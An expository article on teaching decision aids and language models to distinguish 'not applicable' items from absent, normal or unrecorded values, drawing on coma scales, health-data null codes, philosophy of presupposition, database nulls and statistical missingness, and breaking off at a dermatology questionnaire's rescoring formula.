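# Teaching AI decision aids to tell "not applicable" from "absent" or "normal"

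## What it means for an item not to apply

A decision aid is a score, a predictive model or a language model that turns facts about a case into an assessment someone acts on. Examples include a coma score, a bank's model of which customers to phone, and a language model that fills in a hospital checklist from a doctor's notes. These aids use items, which are the individual questions or fields that describe a case. Most items have a true answer for most cases, but occasionally an item has none because it rests on an assumption that is false for that case. The aid still has to put something in the field.

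Suppose an intensive care patient is awake but cannot speak because a breathing tube runs between her vocal cords. She opens her eyes when the nurse comes in and squeezes a hand on request. The nurse is filling in the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside measure of consciousness that the neurosurgeons Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett introduced in 1974. The scale has three parts, for eyes, speech and movement. StatPearls (2026), an online reference work for clinicians, lists five grades for the best verbal response: 1 for no response, 2 for incomprehensible sounds, 3 for inappropriate words, 4 for confused talk and 5 for a patient who is orientated.

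None of the five grades fits her. She made no sound, but the nursing guide *Understanding and Interpreting the Glasgow Coma Scale* defines a 1 as "No audible response, no interfering factor", and her tube is an interfering factor. A 5 would be a guess, however alert she seems. A blank would look like an oversight. The *Frequently Asked Questions* on the scale's website advise writing "NT", for not testable, and giving no total score.

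### Five states

The same box can be in any of five states, depending on the patient and on what the nurse did. The item is *present or abnormal* if someone checked and found the feature, or measured a value outside the healthy or expected range. It is *absent or normal* if someone checked and the feature was not there, or the value fell within the range. It is *not recorded* if a true value exists but nobody measured it or wrote it down. It is *recorded as unknown* if someone tried to find the value, failed, and noted the failure. It is *not applicable* if it has no true value for this case.

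| State | Example: best verbal response | Does a true value exist? | Could more investigation reveal it? | Output of a good aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or abnormal | No tube; the patient talks but gives the wrong year | Yes | Already known | "Confused, grade 4" |
| Absent or normal | No tube; she knows who and where she is, and the date | Yes | Already known | "Orientated, grade 5" |
| Not recorded | No tube; the nurse left the box empty | Yes | Yes, by going back to the bedside | "No entry; assess now" |
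| Recorded as unknown | No tube; she speaks a language nobody on the shift knows, and the nurse noted this | Yes | Often; here an interpreter would do | "Unknown for want of an interpreter; repeat with one" |
| Not applicable | Breathing tube in place | No | No | "Does not apply: breathing tube; no total" |

On most checklists the feature is a symptom, so its absence is a good sign. On the verbal item the feature is speech, so a patient without a tube who stays silent throughout testing gets a 1. That score is an abnormal finding and belongs in the top row, even though the printed grade is "none".

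### What looking harder can settle

The practical test is whether further investigation could supply a value. If the item was "not recorded", someone can go back to the bedside, ring the laboratory or ask the family. No investigation can supply a value for an item that is "not applicable", so examining this patient more carefully or reading further back in her notes will not reveal her best verbal response.

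Whether an item applies can change over time, and one that does not apply now may well apply tomorrow. The staff could take the tube out, at some risk, and she would then have a verbal response. But that value would belong to a patient without a tube at a later hour, and the box for this hour would still have no answer. Similarly, the *Frequently Asked Questions* mention statistical methods for estimating a missing part of the scale from the other two. These estimate what she would probably have scored had she been able to speak, which is reasonable to want to know but is a different question from the one on the form.

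The test also works in only one direction. Finding a value by looking harder shows that the item applied all along, but finding nothing proves very little. NEMSIS's *EMS Charting* (2020), a guide to the US standard for ambulance records, gives the example of a patient whom the crew finds unconscious. The crew enters "Unable to Complete" in the field for when the symptoms began. The symptoms did begin at some point, so a true value exists, even if nobody ever learns it. The value missing from a box that a nurse left empty last Tuesday may be just as impossible to recover. Both are gaps in what people know about the patient, whereas in the case of the tube there is no value to know.

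Whether a value exists can also depend on what the item refers to. Lactate is a substance in the blood that doctors measure in very sick patients. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), a paper on what hospital records can reveal about physiology, points out that a patient has a lactate level whether or not anyone orders the test. The paper still calls the test result "structurally undefined" when no test is done, because there is no result. Both statements are true, since the first is about the blood and the second is about the laboratory report. For a decision aid, it usually makes sense to read the item as the level in the blood, since that is what someone will treat. On that reading, an untested patient's lactate value exists but is not recorded.

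The same distinction applies to the coma scale. The intubated patient still has some level of consciousness, but her best verbal response does not exist. An aid can therefore mark the verbal item as not applicable and still use her eyes and her grip to assess her consciousness.

### The customer nobody ever called

The distinction also applies outside medicine. A bank that sells by phone may store the number of days since it last contacted each customer. If it has never contacted a customer, that number does not exist, and searching the call logs will not find it. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026) use nearly this example in *NANO*, a method for feeding tables into predictive models.

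A public data set on a Portuguese bank's phone campaigns contains such a column, and its documentation shows how easily that meaning can be lost. In the version that R Documentation's *bank* describes, 999 in the days column means that the bank had not contacted the customer before, and the column for the previous campaign's outcome includes the entry "nonexistent". UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page lists the days column only as having missing values. The same description would fit if the bank had lost its call records, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the item did not apply or the record was missing.

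Someone who has read the notes knows that 999 is a filler for customers the bank had not called before. A formula that reads the column as a number of days would treat such a customer as last called about two years and nine months ago. If the filler were 0, the formula would treat the customer as called today.

The two kinds of gap also differ when an aid compares cases. Two customers whom the bank never called are alike in that respect, but two whose call dates the bank lost were probably called on different dates. *Clustering with Missing Features* (2016), a paper on grouping similar records, includes this difference in its distance measure. A feature missing from both records adds a penalty if its values are merely unknown, and adds none if the feature does not exist for either. An aid that cannot distinguish the two kinds of gap cannot apply this rule, and will overestimate or underestimate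 how alike some customers are.

### Two opposite errors

An aid that misreads an inapplicable item can give false reassurance or raise a false alarm. Both can happen to the patient with the tube. Suppose a stroke checklist includes slurred speech. Nobody heard any slurring, so the aid enters "no" and rules out a symptom that nobody could have checked for. On the coma scale, the aid scores the same silence as 1. With the full 4 for eye opening and the full 6 for movement, her total is 11, which is in the 9 to 12 range that clinicians read as a moderate brain injury, although the nurse saw nothing abnormal.

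A blank or zero with no recorded reason is easy to misread in either direction, because the next reader, human or machine, has to guess why it is there. When it is taken for a low value, it looks like good news on items where low is healthy and bad news on items where low is a sign of illness.

In principle, the remedy is a separate code for each reason a value is missing, and several standards already have such codes. HL7, an international body that sets standards for health data, publishes a list called *DataAbsentReason* (2019). Its code "unknown" is for a value that should exist but is not known, with finer codes beneath it for a source who was asked and did not know, and for a question that was never asked. The list also has separate codes for a test that nobody performed and for "not applicable", which covers an element with "no proper value", such as the last menstrual period of a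 male patient. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), part of a standard that official statisticians use to exchange data, has one code for data that cannot exist, another for data that exist but that nobody collected, and a third for senders who do not distinguish the reasons.

Statistical publications mark "not applicable" inconsistently, even within one organisation. The UN Statistics Division's *Explanatory notes* to its yearbook give a single symbol for figures that are "not available or not applicable". Another UN publication, *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2014*, uses two dots for figures that are not available, a dash for nil and a hyphen for not applicable.

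The labels also mean different things in different fields. In the national greenhouse gas reports required under the UNFCCC, the UN's climate convention, "NA" marks an activity that takes place but emits none of the gas in question, which is close to a true zero. "NO" (not occurring) marks an activity that does not take place in the country. *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023), a statistics paper, uses "logical missingness" for values that could not have existed, such as a woman's result on a prostate test. *Clustering with Missing Features* calls such values "absent features", but to a doctor, "absent" means that someone looked and found nothing. Anyone who joins tables from two of these fields has to read both codebooks first.

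### Irrelevant items

People also often write "n/a" when a question has an answer that nobody needs. The ambulance standard's definition of "Not Applicable" covers both this case and questions that don't apply. In *NEMSIS V3 Pertinent Negatives (PN) and NOT Values (NV) Usage*, Jacobson, Davis and colleagues (2013) define the term as meaning that an element is "not applicable or pertinent" to the event, and NEMSIS kept the phrase in a later version of its data dictionary.

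An irrelevant item has a value, but no possible value would change the decision, whereas an inapplicable item has no value at all. Shoe size is irrelevant for the patient with the tube, for example, because a nurse could measure it but no result would change the patient's treatment.

Confusing irrelevance with inapplicability does harm, because irrelevance depends on the decision and inapplicability depends on the case. An intubated patient's shoe size becomes relevant when a physiotherapist wants to get her walking, even though nothing about her has changed, but her verbal response has no value whatever anyone is deciding. An inapplicable item can also be highly relevant. Leng and colleagues note that a missing value for the time since last contact describes the customer's history and helps a model interpret the other columns. Similarly, the breathing tube that makes a verbal response inapplicable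 is itself important information about the patient. An aid that ignores both irrelevant and inapplicable items loses this information.

Unlike many forms, the ambulance standard rightly distinguishes a judgement that an item does not apply from a failure to fill it in. The clinician can choose "Not Applicable" but not "Not Recorded", which the software enters when a field that should apply is blank.

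### Skip rules and abstention

Skip rules can keep many inapplicable questions off a form by using earlier answers to decide whether to ask an item. For example, if the bank has never called a customer, the form omits the days since the last call and the outcome of that call. Leng and colleagues observe that such rules often follow from the definitions of a table's columns and the relations between them, so someone can write them once for the whole table instead of judging every record. MDCalc's *Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS)*, an online calculator for clinicians, effectively has a skip rule for the total. It offers "Not testable" for each of the three parts, and the total score applies only when all three are testable.

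Skip rules have two weak points. First, a skipped item left blank looks the same as one that somebody forgot, so the aid should also record that the rule fired and why. Second, a rule is reliable only if the answer it depends on is reliable. If nobody recorded whether the bank had called the customer before, the aid can't know whether the second item applies, and skipping it assumes something about the customer that the records don't show.

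When a language model answers free-form questions, no form skips the ones that don't apply, so the model has to detect any false assumption in the user's question. It should then abstain, which means declining to give a direct answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions for language models, defines abstention broadly enough to include admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty and pointing out which part of a question has no answer.

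A question that leaves out a detail calls for a different response from one that rests on a false premise. In one example from *AbstentionBench*, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. The weight exists, so the right response is to ask for it. But if a bank clerk asks how many days have passed since the bank last called a customer it has never called, asking for more details would be a mistake, because it would suggest that there is a date to find. The useful reply is to correct the premise by saying that the bank has never called this customer. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly separate questions that more context would settle from those that rest on a false premise. They also have a group of questions with no agreed answer, where more details would not help either.

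Low confidence is only one reason to abstain. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates doubt about whether an answer is correct from the question of whether any answer exists. A nurse who writes "NT" is certain that the item does not apply, because she can see the tube. An aid that abstains only when its confidence falls below some threshold cannot express that certainty, and it may report a wrong grade if its confidence in that grade is high.

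An aid that abstains when a good answer exists makes an error known as over-abstention. The *Frequently Asked Questions* list language differences and hearing loss alongside breathing tubes as things that interfere with testing a patient's speech, but the remedies differ. For a communication barrier, the advice is to adapt the method by changing the language or the examiner, or by writing the questions down. An aid that treats every entry on that list as a reason for "not testable" would discard the verbal response of a deaf patient who could have written down the date.

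## Theory from logic, databases and statistics

Philosophers argued about statements that rest on a false assumption long before decision aids existed. Database designers met the same problem when they had to choose what to store as the spouse's name for an unmarried employee. Statisticians meet it whenever patients in a study may die before the last questionnaire.

### The bald king of France

Bertrand Russell's *On Denoting* (1905) sets out a puzzle about the sentence "The present King of France is bald". By ordinary logic, either that sentence or "The present King of France is not bald" must be true. But France had been a republic since 1870, so its king would not be on a list of everything that is bald or on a list of everything that is not.

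Russell solved the puzzle by breaking "The present King of France is bald" into three claims: someone is now king of France, nobody else is, and that person is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false. "The present King of France is not bald" has two readings. It can mean that France has a king who is not bald, which is false, or that France does not have a bald king, which is true.

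A "no" in a yes/no field has the same two readings. For the intubated patient, "no" to slurred speech can mean that she speaks and her speech is clear, which is false, or only that she is not someone with slurred speech, which is true. The aid's designer could defend the entry on the second reading, but a doctor will nearly always read it the first way, as a report that someone listened to her speak. Russell's analysis suggests giving the hidden claim, that the patient can speak, its own field. If the form also records that she cannot speak, the "no" will mislead far fewer people.

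Peter Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, denied that "The king of France is wise" is false when France has no king. In his view, people who say this take it for granted that there is a king, but they do not assert it. If there is no king, what they say has no truth value. Cohen (2008) explains the reasoning in *Strawson*, a set of lecture notes. The speaker has to pick out a person and then say something about that person. A speaker who fails to pick anyone out has not described anyone, even falsely.

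According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, because without one the sentence would be neither true nor false. Russell agreed that the sentence cannot be true without a king, but held that it is then false.

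On Strawson's view, a field that offers only "yes" and "no" has no correct entry for the intubated patient, so the form needs a third option. On Russell's, "no" is correct if everyone understands it in the weaker sense. Cohen thinks the weak point in Strawson's theory is that it leaves some meaningful sentences neither true nor false, and so needs an explanation of how that can happen. This may be a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but a form needs only one extra box. Tensmeyer reports in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* that Russell called the choice of what to count as "false" "purely a verbal question", though Tensmeyer thinks the two men had a real disagreement. Neither man would accept "her speech is clear" as true, which is the main point for a form designer.

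Strawson later narrowed his claim. In *Identifying reference and truth-values* (1964), he held that a false presupposition removes the truth value in only some cases. One of his examples is "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool". If there is no local pool, most people would call this false, because the sentence is about Jones's morning and the pool is only a detail. The sentence about the king of France lacks a truth value because the king is its topic.

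Forms contain both kinds of item. In a town with no pain clinic, the correct answer to "Did the patient attend the pain clinic last month?" is "no", because the item is about what the patient did. "Was the pain clinic's advice helpful?" has no correct answer there. An aid that marked both as not applicable would abstain on the attendance question when it should answer "no".

Many aids also combine items into rules, so the designer has to decide when a gap in one item leaves the whole rule without a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two systems named after the logician Stephen Kleene. In the weak system, a gap in any part leaves the whole without a truth value. In the strong system, the whole still has a truth value if the other parts are enough to determine it. Suppose a protocol calls the stroke team when a patient has a drooping face or slurred speech, and the intubated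 patient's face droops. The weak system gives no result, but the strong system has the aid call the team, which is clearly what the protocol's writers would want. The Glasgow Coma Scale total is different because it is the sum of three scores, and no two of them determine it.

### A course that nobody taught

In the late 1970s, Jerrold Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* applied these ideas to programs that let people query a database in plain English. Kaplan made up an exchange with a typical system of the time. The user asks which students got an F in CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system returns an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed the course, and the system answers no. It answers zero when asked how many people passed, and no when asked whether the course was given that spring.

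All four replies are correct, but the first three mislead. Kaplan called this "stonewalling". People expect a helpful respondent to correct their mistakes, so a bare "none" confirms the user's belief that the course took place.

Kaplan distinguished two ways a question can rest on a false claim. A question *presupposes* a claim if every direct answer implies it. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes lessons, because any day given as an answer implies that he does. A question *presumes* a claim if all but one of its direct answers imply it. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took the exam. "Yes" implies that she did, but "no" is also true if she never took it. A false presupposition therefore leaves no correct direct answer, while a false presumption leaves one, which is misleading.

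The two items for the intubated patient differ in this way. "Slurred speech: yes or no" presumes that she can speak, so "no" is literally true but misleading. The best verbal response presumes that a nurse can test her speech. Even the lowest grade requires that nothing interferes with the test, so every grade is wrong. False reassurance is therefore probably easiest to miss on yes/no checklists, where the misleading entry is also true.

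Kaplan's own system, CO-OP, corrected such premises. Given the question "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", it worked as follows:

1. It parsed the question into four sets (students, Fs, courses and linguistics) and the links between them.
2. It ran the whole query. If the query found anything, CO-OP printed the result and stopped.
3. If the query found nothing, CO-OP ran a smaller query for each connected part of the question. It checked whether the database held any students, any Fs, any linguistics courses, any students who got Fs, and so on, up to nine parts in all.
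4. It reported the smallest part that came back empty, for example "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

The method needs no special knowledge of universities, because it takes the premises from the wording of the question and the facts from the database. It adds no running time when a query succeeds. Kaplan tried it on a working database that the US National Center for Atmospheric Research used to track its computer users and their projects. When asked who sponsored active projects in mass storage, CO-OP replied that it did not know of any projects in mass storage. A question about NASA's sponsorship of numerical methods contained no false premise but returned no results, so CO-OP gave a negative reply and offered a list of NASA's other projects.

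Kaplan showed a sample session but did not count how often the corrections were right or useful. The method looks for false premises only when the result is empty, and the only premise it can test is that some set has members. In the same session, the user asked for "the contact" at NASA headquarters, which had several, and CO-OP listed them all without comment. The method also cannot check a premise that the database has no field for. If a hospital's table has no column for breathing tubes, no smaller query will reveal why a patient was silent. A language model working from a short note may have the same limitation.

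### What an empty cell means in a database

CO-OP's wording, "I don't know of any", was cautious. Kaplan could have had it reply that there were no linguistics courses, but that would have relied on the *closed-world assumption* that anything the database does not state is false. The assumption is sensible for a complete list, such as a station's timetable, where the lack of an entry for 9.40 means that there is no train then. It is dangerous for a patient's allergy list, where the lack of an entry for penicillin may only mean that nobody asked.

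The usual alternative is the open-world assumption, which treats anything the database does not state as unknown. This is safer for allergies but still wrong for the patient with the tube. Her verbal response is inapplicable, but instead of treating it as absent, as the closed-world assumption does, the open-world assumption treats it as missing information that someone might yet find.

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, lets designers mark a gap in the data with NULL. Comparing anything with NULL gives a third truth value, "unknown", instead of true or false, and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. *Querying Relational Databases with Null Values* gives the example of a query for all students whose grade average is either below 3.0 or at least 3.0. Every possible average meets that condition, but the query leaves out any student whose average is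 NULL, because both halves of the condition are then unknown and SQL evaluates "unknown or unknown" as unknown.

Whether this omission is a mistake depends on why the cell is NULL. If a clerk forgot to enter the average, the student still has one, and it must fall on one side of 3.0 or the other, so the student belongs in the result. A student in the first week of the first term has no average, so leaving that student out is correct. SQL uses the same NULL in both cases, so it must treat them alike. Kuznetsov (2023) calls this use of one universal null with three-valued logic conceptually inconsistent.

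Averages raise the same problem. SQL's averaging function skips NULLs, which is right when the item does not apply. When the values exist but nobody recorded them, skipping them is safe only if they resemble the recorded ones.

Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model on which SQL databases are based, later proposed replacing the single marker for missing values with two, one for values that are applicable and one for values that are not. If a supplier can provide a part but nobody has entered its price, the price is applicable, and someone will probably enter it later. The name of an unmarried employee's spouse is inapplicable. So is the sales commission of an employee who does not sell anything, and in this case the database can often assign the right marker based on the employee's job, much as a skip rule would.

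Codd insisted that these were marks and not values. Some of his critics wanted each column to reserve an ordinary value to stand for "missing", as the Portuguese bank did with 999 days. Software can add, average or compare such a value by mistake. It cannot do so with a mark, because Codd also laid down what happens in arithmetic:

| Sum | Result under Codd's rules |
|---|---|
| value + value | value |
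| value + missing but applicable | missing but applicable |
| value + inapplicable | inapplicable |
| missing but applicable + inapplicable | inapplicable |

These rules work well for the coma scale. The intubated patient's verbal item is inapplicable, so her total is too, as the scale's own guidance requires. But if a receptionist has a salary of 30,000 and an inapplicable commission, Codd's rules make the total pay inapplicable when it should be 30,000. The coma total needs all three parts to mean anything, while total pay is the sum of whatever someone earns. No general rule can tell these cases apart, so whoever writes a formula must specify how it handles an inapplicable part. Codd admitted that his treatment of missing information had a weaker theoretical foundation than the rest of his model.

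### Codes for the reason

Health-data standards have gone further than Codd's two marks. HL7, whose list of reasons for absent data appeared earlier, also maintains a set of codes called *null flavours*, which its *CodeSystem* (2019) describes as "specifying why a valid value is not present". Like that list and Codd's marks, the null flavours separate "unknown" from "not applicable".

Other codes, such as "not asked" and "asked but unknown", explain why an applicable value is missing. "Temporarily unavailable" means that the sender expects to have the information later, as with a pending laboratory result. "Masked" means that the sender has the information but is withholding it, for example for privacy. HL7 warns that this code can itself breach confidentiality, because it reveals that there is something to withhold.

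HL7 also uses several of these codes in its expanded yes/no indicator, which adds options such as "not applicable" and "asked but unknown" to "yes" and "no". "Not applicable" is in effect the third option needed under Strawson's theory, while "asked but unknown" records ignorance separately.

FHIR, HL7's newer standard for exchanging health records, uses the *DataAbsentReason* list instead. A FHIR measurement record keeps the reason in a separate field from the value, which a sender may fill in only if the value is empty. The sender therefore cannot record both a coma grade of 1 and "not applicable" for the same item, and a program that averages the grades will not include a code by accident.

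One objection to having many kinds of null comes from logic. If each kind needs its own truth value, two kinds need a four-valued logic, a dozen need far more values, and hardly anyone could predict what a query would return. O'Reilly's *A Relational Approach to Missing Information*, an appendix to a textbook on SQL, rejects nulls and uses only true and false. It still allows for any number of kinds of missing information, so the reason a value is missing can be recorded without nulls. A designer can do this with separate tables, one for the commissions people have earned, one for sales staff whose commission nobody has entered, and one for employees who do not sell. The designer can also put the reason in an ordinary column. The statement "the reason is 'not applicable'" is then either true or false, so the logic needs no extra values.

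A more practical objection is that people will choose the wrong code. A busy nurse given seven reasons may pick the first on the list or none at all. Several reasons could also fit the same case. If a confused patient cannot say when his symptoms began but his daughter will arrive in an hour, both "asked but unknown" and "temporarily unavailable" are reasonable. Codd conceded that any systematic treatment of missing values takes some learning, and thought only his two kinds of missing value justified general support in database software.

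HL7 arranges the codes in a hierarchy. "No information", which HL7 describes as the most general code, is at the top, so a sender who does not know the reason for a gap need not invent one. But "no information" is also the default, so it is the easiest code to send when nobody has thought about the reason. A hospital whose software sends it for every gap meets the standard but loses the distinction between inapplicable and missing.

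If a form has room for only two codes, they should be "does not apply" and "applies, but the value is missing". Confusing "not asked" with "asked but unknown" may lead to an unnecessary phone call, but confusing either with "not applicable" makes someone look for a nonexistent value or fail to look for a real one.

### What Rubin's three mechanisms assume

Statisticians have mostly asked instead whether the gaps in a table will bias the results. Most use Donald Rubin's 1976 classification, which sorts gaps by what makes them more or less likely. In the usual notation, X is the complete table of values and R records whether each cell is observed (R = 1) or empty (R = 0).

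| Mechanism | What the chance of a gap depends on | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the table | P(R given X) = P(R) | A machine fault spoils some blood tests |
| Missing at random | Only values that someone observed | P(R given X) = P(R given the observed part of X) | Doctors order a test less often for older patients, and every patient's age is on file |
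| Missing not at random | The missing values themselves, even after allowing for the observed ones | No simplification | A patient's asthma is too severe for her to reach the clinic for the breathing test that would have shown it |

The class of missingness determines what an analyst can safely do. According to Mitra, McGough and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from data with structured missingness*, dropping incomplete rows loses precision but adds no bias if values are missing completely at random. If values are missing at random, dropping rows can bias the results, but an analyst can sometimes correct for this by estimating the missing values from the observed ones. If values are missing not at random, analysts cannot determine the size of the bias from the data, so they typically try several assumptions and see how much the results change.

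All three definitions assume that every empty cell hides a true value. Each formula refers to X, the complete table, including the unobserved cells. *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* draws every cell in its diagrams as a solid square for the "true underlying value", whether or not anyone observed it. It makes sense to ask whether the asthma patient's low reading caused the gap, because she would have had a low reading if she had reached the clinic.

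Suppose a trial asks patients to rate their quality of life six months after treatment. One patient has moved house and never receives the questionnaire. She still has a quality of life, and any of Rubin's three mechanisms might explain why her score is missing. Another patient died in the fourth month. He has no quality of life at six months, so it makes no sense to ask whether his score affected its chance of being missing. Statisticians call this problem *truncation by death*.

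An analyst who classes the dead patient's score as missing not at random assumes that a score exists, probably a low one, since patients who die have often been very ill. The analyst may then try to estimate it, but that estimate would describe how the patient would have felt had he lived.

Leaving out the dead can also mislead. If a drug does nothing for quality of life but kills the frailest patients, the average among survivors will rise and the drug will seem to help. One option is to report the number of deaths next to the survivors' average. Another, common in health economics, is to give death a score of 0. This can be reasonable, but the 0 is the analyst's judgment of how bad death is, not a measurement. A third option is to compare only patients who would have survived on either treatment. This comparison is fair, but nobody can directly observe who those patients are, so the result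 depends on assumptions that the trial cannot test.

### Structured missingness

Rubin's scheme has another gap, which has become more important as researchers combine larger data sets. It deals mainly with how gaps relate to values, and says little about how they relate to one another. In practice, gaps often come in blocks. Mitra and colleagues call this *structured missingness* and list five common causes:

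- linking data from different sources, when each source covers only some of the people
- combining measurements made at different scales, such as fine satellite maps and coarse rainfall records
- failures that affect a whole batch, such as a broken sensor
- skip rules in surveys, which can leave a whole group of questions empty
- differences between people in their bodies, habits and interests

*A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* gives a mathematical account in which the chance that a value is missing can depend on which other values are missing, as well as on the values themselves. This dependence can be weak, as when patients who miss one clinic visit are more likely to miss the next, or strong, as when a study drops anyone who misses a visit, so all their later data are certain to be missing.

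Structured missingness, where gaps in the data form a pattern, is different from inapplicability, though the two often occur together. A broken sensor and a survey's skip rule can each leave a solid block of empty cells. There was still a temperature to measure while the sensor was broken, but a question about children's schooling has no answer for someone without children. An analyst cannot tell from the pattern alone whether values exist, and needs to know how the data came about.

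*A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* therefore treats logical missingness, its term for values that could not exist, separately from its main scheme. It compares these gaps to "structural zeros" in tables of counts, which are cells that must be zero by definition, however large the sample. By contrast, if a survey finds no left-handed dentists in a small town, a larger sample might find some. The paper recommends ignoring logically missing cells or giving them no weight, and analysing the remaining gaps as ordinary missing data.

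Mitra and colleagues give an example from a US cancer database of about 100,000 patients. It has large gaps in its values for PSA (a blood test used in screening for prostate cancer), CA125 (a blood marker for ovarian cancer) and the Gleason score (which grades prostate tumours). The researchers say nobody should estimate these values for patients outside the relevant group.

The advice is sound, but the three gaps are not all the same kind. A patient without a prostate tumour has no Gleason score, because there is nothing to grade. PSA and CA125 are substances in the blood, and a sensitive test can find traces of PSA in women and some CA125 in men, so those values exist even though doctors have no reason to measure them for these cancers. The researchers describe the measurements as not clinically relevant "(or possible)" for some groups, and so group irrelevance with inapplicability.

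The abbreviation "N/A" adds to the confusion because it can mean "not applicable" or "not available". The Turing Way, an online handbook for data scientists, illustrates structured missingness with a table in which several blood pressure readings are "N/A" because the participants, who were older and less mobile, could not get to the clinic. They had a blood pressure, so "N/A" here must mean "not available".

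### Writing the distinction down

A small addition to Rubin's notation is enough to separate inapplicable items from missing ones. For each case and item:

- A is 1 if the item applies to the case and 0 if it does not.
- R is 1 if the record contains the item's value and 0 if it does not.
- X is the value, and it is defined only when A = 1.

Nobody can observe a value that does not exist, so R can be 1 only if A is 1. This leaves three possible combinations, which cover the five states from the previous section:

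| A | R | X | State | Codd's mark | HL7 null flavour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Defined and known | Present or abnormal; absent or normal | None | None |
| 1 | 0 | Defined but missing | Not recorded | Missing but applicable | "Not asked" or "unknown" |
| 1 | 0 | Defined but missing | Recorded as unknown | Missing but applicable | "Asked but unknown" |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | Not applicable | Inapplicable | "Not applicable" |

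The fourth combination, A = 0 with R = 1, is a recorded value for an item that does not apply. It can only be an error, and software can catch it whenever the record shows that A is 0. For example, a coma chart might list a breathing tube in one field and a verbal score of 1 in another.

Most data files store only whether a cell is empty, which amounts to storing R without A. The share of empty cells is then a sum of two quantities that the file cannot separate:

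P(R = 0) = P(A = 0) + P(A = 1 and R = 0)

Rubin's three definitions still work if the analyst applies them only to cases where A = 1. In those cases, every empty cell has a true value that is missing from the data, so it makes sense to ask what made the value more likely to be missing. An average of X over all cases is undefined if some cases have no X, so the quantity to estimate is the average among cases where A = 1.

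Sometimes A is missing, for example when nobody recorded whether a silent patient had a tube. The accurate code is then HL7's "no information", and the next step is to find out whether the patient had one.

### Ten patients

In a made-up example, ten patients rate their quality of life from 0 to 100 at the start of a study, and the researchers send them the same questionnaire six months later. Six reply, one has moved away and three have died. Every patient who replied scored exactly 10 points higher than at the start, so the analyst fills both kinds of gap in the same way, giving the patient who moved and the three who died their starting scores plus 10.

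| Patient | Score at start | At six months | A | R | Recorded score | Filled-in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Replied | 1 | 1 | 80 | |
| 2 | 60 | Replied | 1 | 1 | 70 | |
| 3 | 65 | Replied | 1 | 1 | 75 | |
| 4 | 50 | Replied | 1 | 1 | 60 | |
| 5 | 75 | Replied | 1 | 1 | 85 | |
| 6 | 40 | Replied | 1 | 1 | 50 | |
| 7 | 60 | Moved away | 1 | 0 | | 70 |
| 8 | 20 | Died | 0 | 0 | | 30 |
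| 9 | 30 | Died | 0 | 0 | | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | Died | 0 | 0 | | 20 |

The six recorded scores add up to 420, which gives a mean of 70. Filling in a score for patient 7 is reasonable, since she has a quality of life and the estimate may be close to it. The total becomes 490 for seven patients, and the mean is still 70. Filling in scores for the three dead patients, who have no quality of life to estimate, adds 90 points, so the total is 580 for ten patients and the mean falls by 12 points to 58.

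The shift equals the share of inapplicable cases multiplied by the difference between their average filled-in score and the average score among cases where the item applies. Here that is 0.3 × (30 − 70) = −12. If the analyst had entered 0 for the dead patients, the shift would have been 0.3 × (0 − 70) = −21, for a mean of 49.

Filling the three cells with the average of 70 would leave the mean unchanged, but the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary, would fall from 11.9 for the seven living patients to 9.7 for all ten. The study would also seem to have three more scores than it could have collected. Both changes would make its result look more precise than it is.

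An analyst who saw only the empty cells could easily make this mistake while following standard advice. Three of the four missing scores belong to the patients with the lowest starting scores, and every patient's starting score is recorded. The missing scores therefore appear to be missing at random, and a recommended remedy is to estimate them from the observed scores. The analyst can tell only from the column recording deaths that three of these four patients died and have no score to estimate. With that column, the analyst can report that seven of the ten patients were alive at six months and that their estimated mean score was 70.

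## Rescoring studies of questionnaires and clinical scales

When a scale mishandles items that do not apply, researchers can often measure the effect by rescoring the original answers under a different rule and comparing the totals. Dermatologists have done this with a questionnaire that lets patients answer "not relevant". Intensive care researchers use several rules to score coma in patients who cannot speak, and these can give the same patient very different scores.

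### "Not relevant" on a skin questionnaire

The Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI), which Andrew Finlay and Gul Khan published in 1994, is the most common quality-of-life questionnaire for people with psoriasis. Patients answer ten questions about how much their skin has interfered with their life over the past week. The first two cover symptoms and embarrassment, and the other eight cover shopping and housework, clothes, social life, sport, work or study, relationships, sex and the burden of treatment. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "very much", so the total ranges from 0 to 30, and a higher total means more interference.

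The last eight questions also offer the answer "not relevant", for example for someone who plays no sport. The official scoring gives this answer 0, the same as "not at all". *A Rasch model analysis of two interpretations of 'not relevant' responses* (Rencz, Mitev and colleagues, 2021) reports that in studies from the United States and Europe, between 22.1% and 48.0% of psoriasis patients gave this answer at least once. In the paper's own data on 425 Hungarian patients, 166 (39%) did, most often for sport, sex and work.

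These zeros matter because treatment can depend on the total. Many national guidelines class psoriasis as moderate to severe only if the DLQI is above 10 and the PASI, a doctor's rating of how much skin the disease affects and how badly, is at least 10. They use this definition to decide who can have stronger drugs that act on the whole body, including biologics. Suppose a retired woman who plays no sport ticks "not relevant" for work and for sport, and scores 9 on the other eight questions. Her official total is 9, so she does not qualify, whatever her PASI.

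Rencz and other colleagues had proposed an alternative, the DLQI-R (the R is for "relevant"), in 2018. It replaces each "not relevant" with the patient's average score on the questions that do apply. If a patient gives *k* such answers, this works out as:

DLQI-R = total points × 10 / (10 − *k*)

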